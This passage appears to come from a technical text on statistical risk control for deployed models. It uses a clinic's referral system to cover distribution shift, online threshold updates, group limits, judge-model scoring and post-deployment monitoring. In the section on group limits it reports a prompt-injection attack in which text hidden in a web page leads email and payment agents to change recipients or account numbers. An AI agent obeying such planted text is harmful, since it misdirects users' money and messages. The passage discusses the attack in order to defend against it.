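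In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study a problem very close to the clinic's. At most a fraction α of a system's answers may be wrong, and the system must answer at least a fraction β of the cases at the new site. A 20% referral limit means β = 80%. Testing the error limit uses labelled calibration data, but unlabelled cases from the new site are enough to test the share answered. Liu and colleagues prove that if the user knows only an upper bound on the weights, no procedure can handle every shift within that bound, however large the samples.

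They also audited several methods under 1,024 combinations of conditions. With exact weights, their method certified a setting in 583 of them and never broke a limit. With weights estimated for groups fixed in advance, it again broke no limits but certified a setting in only 8, so accounting for the uncertainty in the weights removed almost all of its power. Three simpler methods, which don't guarantee both limits under shift, showed statistically clear violations in 40, 108 and 662 combinations. The worst of them treated its estimates as exact.

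In an experiment on real data, Liu and colleagues calibrated a question-answering system on SQuAD and tried to certify it for NewsQA, but the method certified nothing. They later judged that the system probably couldn't answer the required share of questions at any of the error limits they considered.

### Adjusting the threshold as cases arrive

Online methods drop the assumption of a fixed distribution and correct the setting after each outcome. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed the basic rule in 2021. For the clinic, it would change the width λ of the referral band after each patient:

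new λ = old λ + γ(L − α),

where L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.01 and α = 0.10, a wrong answer widens the band by 0.009 and any other outcome narrows it by 0.001. Adding up the changes over T patients gives

average loss − α = (final λ − first λ)/(γT).

If λ stays between 0 and 1, the average loss is within 1/(γT) of the limit. This means a gap of at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 patients and one point after 10,000. The result holds for any sequence of patients, but it covers only the long-run average, so losses may still exceed the limit for long stretches.

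Kotte compared this rule with a fixed threshold on language models that could decline to answer. (The update printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make a model answer more often after errors.) The table shows how often each method broke its limit.

| Change after calibration | Fixed threshold | Online rule |
|---|---|---|
| Later part of the same dataset | 15 of 25 runs | 1 of 25 runs |
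| Difficult examples up to three times as common | up to 56% | under 12% |
| A different dataset, with no recalibration | 14 of 16 runs | 14 of 16 runs |

The online rule failed on new datasets because the models were too weak for them. If the models had answered everything, their error rates would have been between 40% and 84%, against a limit of 10%. A model with a 40% error rate has to decline at least a third of its inputs to reach 10%, according to the earlier formula for the minimum share of declined cases. In some runs, the online rule kept errors at or below 10% of all inputs, but the models declined 75% to 100% of those inputs.

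The clinic couldn't accept that result, because the rule reduces errors by referring more patients and ignores the referral limit.

### When people react to the system

The model's own decisions can also change who comes to the clinic. If it clears most patients within minutes, local doctors may start sending people with vaguer symptoms. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, handle such reactions by relaxing the setting in steps:

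1. Start with the most cautious setting, for example by referring everyone.
2. Collect new labelled cases while this setting is in use.
3. On these cases, calculate the score of each less cautious setting. Add a confidence margin, plus τ times the size of the step, to allow for people's reactions.
4. Move to the least cautious setting whose total is within the limit. Repeat until the steps become small.

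Suppose the clinic collects 1,000 new patients per step and plans for at most ten steps, each with failure probability δ/10 = 0.01. Hoeffding's margin is then 4.8 points. With τ = 0.2, narrowing the band by 0.1 adds 2 points, so the clinic can take this step only if the score at the new width is at most 3.2%.

The user must choose τ from knowledge of the problem, and the guarantee fails if people react more strongly than τ allows. Li and colleagues also assume that the distribution depends only on the current setting, which leaves out habits that change slowly. Their method needs a monotone loss and a starting point with zero loss. Referring everyone gives zero error loss but breaks the referral limit from the first day, so the method suits the error limit alone.

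### When the examples are not independent

Suppose the 1,000 calibration images come from 250 patients with four images each, and the model is either right on all four of a patient's images or wrong on all four. The clinic then has only 250 independent results. If it runs the exact binomial test as though it had 1,000, a setting with an error rate just above 10% passes about 23% of the time instead of 10%.

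Using one image per patient fixes this, and so does averaging the loss over each patient's images and testing the 250 averages. Running the model several times on each image, like using several images of the same patient, doesn't add independent patients.

### Averages hide groups

A 10% limit on the error rate across all patients allows a group that makes up 5% of them to get a wrong answer every time, as long as the others do well enough. If the limit is α, a group with a share p of the cases can have a risk as high as α/p, up to the maximum possible loss.

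*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in language-model agents that send emails or make payments. Text hidden in a web page can trick such an agent into changing the recipient or the account number. Fields like these made up about 12% of all the fields the agents filled in, so an overall limit of 1% could allow an attacker to change about 8% of these sensitive fields. On one benchmark with a 10% overall limit, attackers succeeded in only 2.9% of all fields, but they succeeded in every recipient or account field they attacked.

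The remedy is to give each group its own limit, either through an ordinary test within the group or through the class-conditional rewriting from earlier. With a separate threshold and a 1% limit for the recipient and account fields, the violation rate was at most 0.3% for all six models, compared with up to 21.2% for methods with a single threshold. However, the score used in this comparison relied on the attacker's text, which a deployed system wouldn't have, and the separate thresholds blocked so much that the measure of useful work was only 9% to 15%.

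Group limits also protect against changes in the mix of groups. If the error rate is within 10% for patients over 70 and for younger patients, it is within 10% for any mixture of the two. The clinic then doesn't need to reweight its data for the second site, provided the distribution of cases within each age group is the same at both sites.

To guarantee a limit for every group, the exact binomial test needs a large enough sample from each one, which is about 190 patients per group for one setting and a 10% limit. For a group that makes up 5% of patients, that means labelling about 3,800 patients, unless the clinic can recruit the group's members separately. A 1% limit requires at least 230 members of each group, even if the sample contains no errors.

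Rahman and colleagues had this problem with passwords and other credentials. Their calibration sets contained between 0 and 22 such fields, far too few to certify a 1% limit, so they pooled these fields with other high-risk ones. Pooling makes a certificate possible, but the pool's average can again hide a group that exceeds the limit.

No amount of data can cover every possible group, because the patients whom the model gets wrong are themselves a group, with an error rate of 100%. Even covering every combination of ten yes-or-no attributes would take about 195,000 patients, at 190 for each of the 1,024 combinations. The clinic can protect only groups that it has defined beforehand and can identify in its calibration data.

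### Averages hide rare large losses

Suppose a model outlines tumours and must miss no more than 10% of each tumour on average. It meets this limit if it misses a tenth of every tumour. It also meets the limit if it misses one tumour in ten completely and outlines the rest perfectly, which is much worse for the patients whose tumours it misses.

Quantile risk control limits how often the loss may be large. The clinic might allow the model to miss more than 30% of the tumour in at most 5% of images, which means the 95% quantile of the loss must be at most 0.30. To test this, the clinic gives each image a new loss of 1 if the model missed more than 30% of the tumour and 0 otherwise, then runs the exact binomial test with a limit of 5%. With 1,000 images and δ = 0.10, a setting passes if at most 40 images have a new loss of 1. The clinic can take the maximum of this p-value and the others, so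 δ stays the same.

The test works even if the loss has no upper limit, which makes it useful for treatment costs. But its result doesn't depend on how large the losses above the chosen value are. A setting passes whether the model misses 31% of the tumour in those 40 images or all of it. *Prompt Risk Control* bounds the whole quantile function at once, and a user can derive limits on many other measures of the tail from that bound.

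### When another model does the scoring

In the MultiRisk experiment, Joshi and colleagues set limits on other models' ratings of the answers. If a judge model fails to detect a certain kind of harmful answer, the guarantee doesn't cover it, however many examples the user collects.

For losses of 0 or 1, the true risk equals the rate of failures that the judge reports, plus the rate of failures that it misses, minus its rate of false alarms. Suppose a provider wants at most 8% of answers to be harmful by human standards. It can set a limit of 5% on answers that the judge marks as harmful and 3% on harmful answers that the judge passes, both as shares of all answers. If the true rate is above 8%, at least one of these limits is exceeded, so the provider can test each at the full δ and certify only if both tests pass.

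Only the second test needs human labels. To pass it with 500 randomly chosen answers and δ = 0.10, the judge can miss at most 9 harmful answers. The provider has to run this test for each setting, because the judge might miss more harmful answers under one setting than another. The provider also has to repeat the test whenever the judge changes.

Human labels have a similar limitation. If the clinic's reference labels come from one radiologist, the certificate limits disagreement with that radiologist, and any disease that both the model and the radiologist miss counts as a correct answer.

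### New releases, new limits and new models

Labelled patients are expensive to obtain, so the clinic may want to test every new release on the same 1,000 patients. Ten releases then need the same correction as ten settings, even if nobody looks at the results between releases, so the clinic has to test each release at δ/10.

The problem gets worse if developers study the system's errors on the calibration patients and fix them. The next release then depends on those patients, so a p-value computed from their data is no longer valid. The safe solution is to test the new release on a new sample of patients.

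A less demanding repair also works if the clinic fixes one pair of thresholds for each release and tells the developers only whether the release passed. As long as every release passes, the developers learn nothing that could make the next one depend on the particular patients in the sample. The releases therefore form a fixed sequence, and the clinic can test each one at the full δ until the first failure, after which it needs new patients.

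A team that wants to continue after a failure has to allow for every possible history of passes and failures. Across ten releases, there are 1,023 possible versions, so each test runs at level δ/1,023. With a 10% limit and the exact binomial test, the largest number of errors that still passes falls from 87 to about 65.

Some teams add new patients to the calibration set and recompute the threshold every week, but the ordinary conformal guarantee covers a single calibration with a fixed number of examples. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) develops a version that stays valid through repeated recalibration, including under distribution shift if the weights are known.

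The proof of familywise control doesn't cover limits that change after the results are in, because it requires a fixed set of bad settings and the limits determine which settings are bad. If the clinic searches 30 pairs with Bonferroni's rule and then picks both limits to suit the results, its failure probability can rise from δ to 2δ. With fixed-sequence testing, it can rise even further.

The clinic can either write down a sequence of limits beforehand, as it did after an empty result, or calculate upper bounds on both risks for all 30 pairs at level δ/60. All 60 bounds hold together with probability at least 90%, so the clinic can choose its limits afterwards. With 1,000 patients, the second option raises Hoeffding's margin only from 5.3 to 5.7 percentage points.

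A certificate also applies to only one model. If a supplier updates the model, the same thresholds apply to different scores, and the old calibration no longer guarantees the result. The clinic normally has to calibrate again, but a small update may need no new labels. The new version can be wrong where the old one was right only if their outputs differ. If the old version is wrong on at most 9% of images and the two versions differ on at most 1%, the new version is wrong on at most 10%. The clinic can test the 1% limit on unlabelled images, and it can test the 9% limit on the old calibration patients if it didn't choose the old thresholds by searching on those patients.

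### A proof covers every input

A certificate of this kind permits failures at a known rate. Even if the model makes no serious mistake on 1,000 patients, the exact binomial test at δ = 0.10 can't rule out a rate of 0.23%, which would mean 2,300 serious mistakes per million patients. More data would lower that figure, but never to zero.

By contrast, a proof can show that a particular failure never happens. If the clinic's software sends every child's image to a doctor before the model processes it, a programmer can verify this from a few lines of code. The result holds for every image, including those designed to fool the model. It still depends on the recorded age being correct and on the software running as written.

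Rahman and colleagues describe systems that apply the same idea to language-model agents. CaMeL, for example, isolates high-risk tool calls from untrusted text. The strongest systems of this kind guarantee noninterference, meaning that untrusted text can't affect a protected field at all. This guarantee matters when an attacker chooses the inputs, because a 1% average over past cases is weak evidence of how a system will perform against an attacker who repeats the one trick that works.

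Nobody can prove in this way that the model never misses a disease, because no one has a formal definition of what the disease looks like in an image. The clinic therefore needs fixed rules for failures it can define exactly and statistical limits for the rest.

### What monitoring has to supply

After deployment, the clinic has to check whether its limits still hold. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma et al., 2025) reverses the earlier betting test, so the gambler now bets that the risk is above the limit. After each case, the test multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + ν(L − α), and the clinic raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/δ. If the risk stays within its limit, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, no matter how the patients change.

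With a 10% limit and a stake of ν = 1, a wrong answer multiplies the capital by 1.9 and any other outcome by 0.9. If the error rate has already jumped to 20% when monitoring starts, the alarm comes after about 60 cases on average at δ = 0.10. If the rate is only 12%, the alarm takes about 1,100 cases even with the best fixed stake. At 20 checked cases a week, that is about three weeks for the 20% rate and about a year for the 12% rate.

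A long period with a low error rate can delay the alarm. After 1,000 cases with 6% errors, a gambler who always stakes 1 has lost nearly all the capital and needs more than 1,000 further cases to detect an error rate of 20%. The clinic could reset the capital every month, but then the false-alarm probability of δ would apply to each month separately.

Monitoring also needs labels for the images the model answers, since those are the only ones it can get wrong. Doctors routinely read only the images it refers, so the clinic has to send them a random sample of the answered ones as well. Labels for the answered cases alone are not enough either. Kotte shows that if a system learns only those outcomes, no method can guarantee the error rate among its answers at all times under arbitrary shift. A monitor that saw every outcome, and let the model answer only when the evidence was strong enough,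 stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers to new datasets.

The clinic can track referrals without labels, but it needs a separate monitor for each limit. Either monitor can raise a false alarm, so each should run at δ/2. Timans and colleagues also point out that their guarantee covers each threshold separately. A clinic that keeps switching to whichever pair hasn't yet raised an alarm needs a further correction.

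An alarm doesn't identify the cause or provide new thresholds. If the clinic had only an error limit, it could refer everyone until it recalibrated. The referral limit rules that out, so the clinic should decide before deployment which limit it would break in an emergency.
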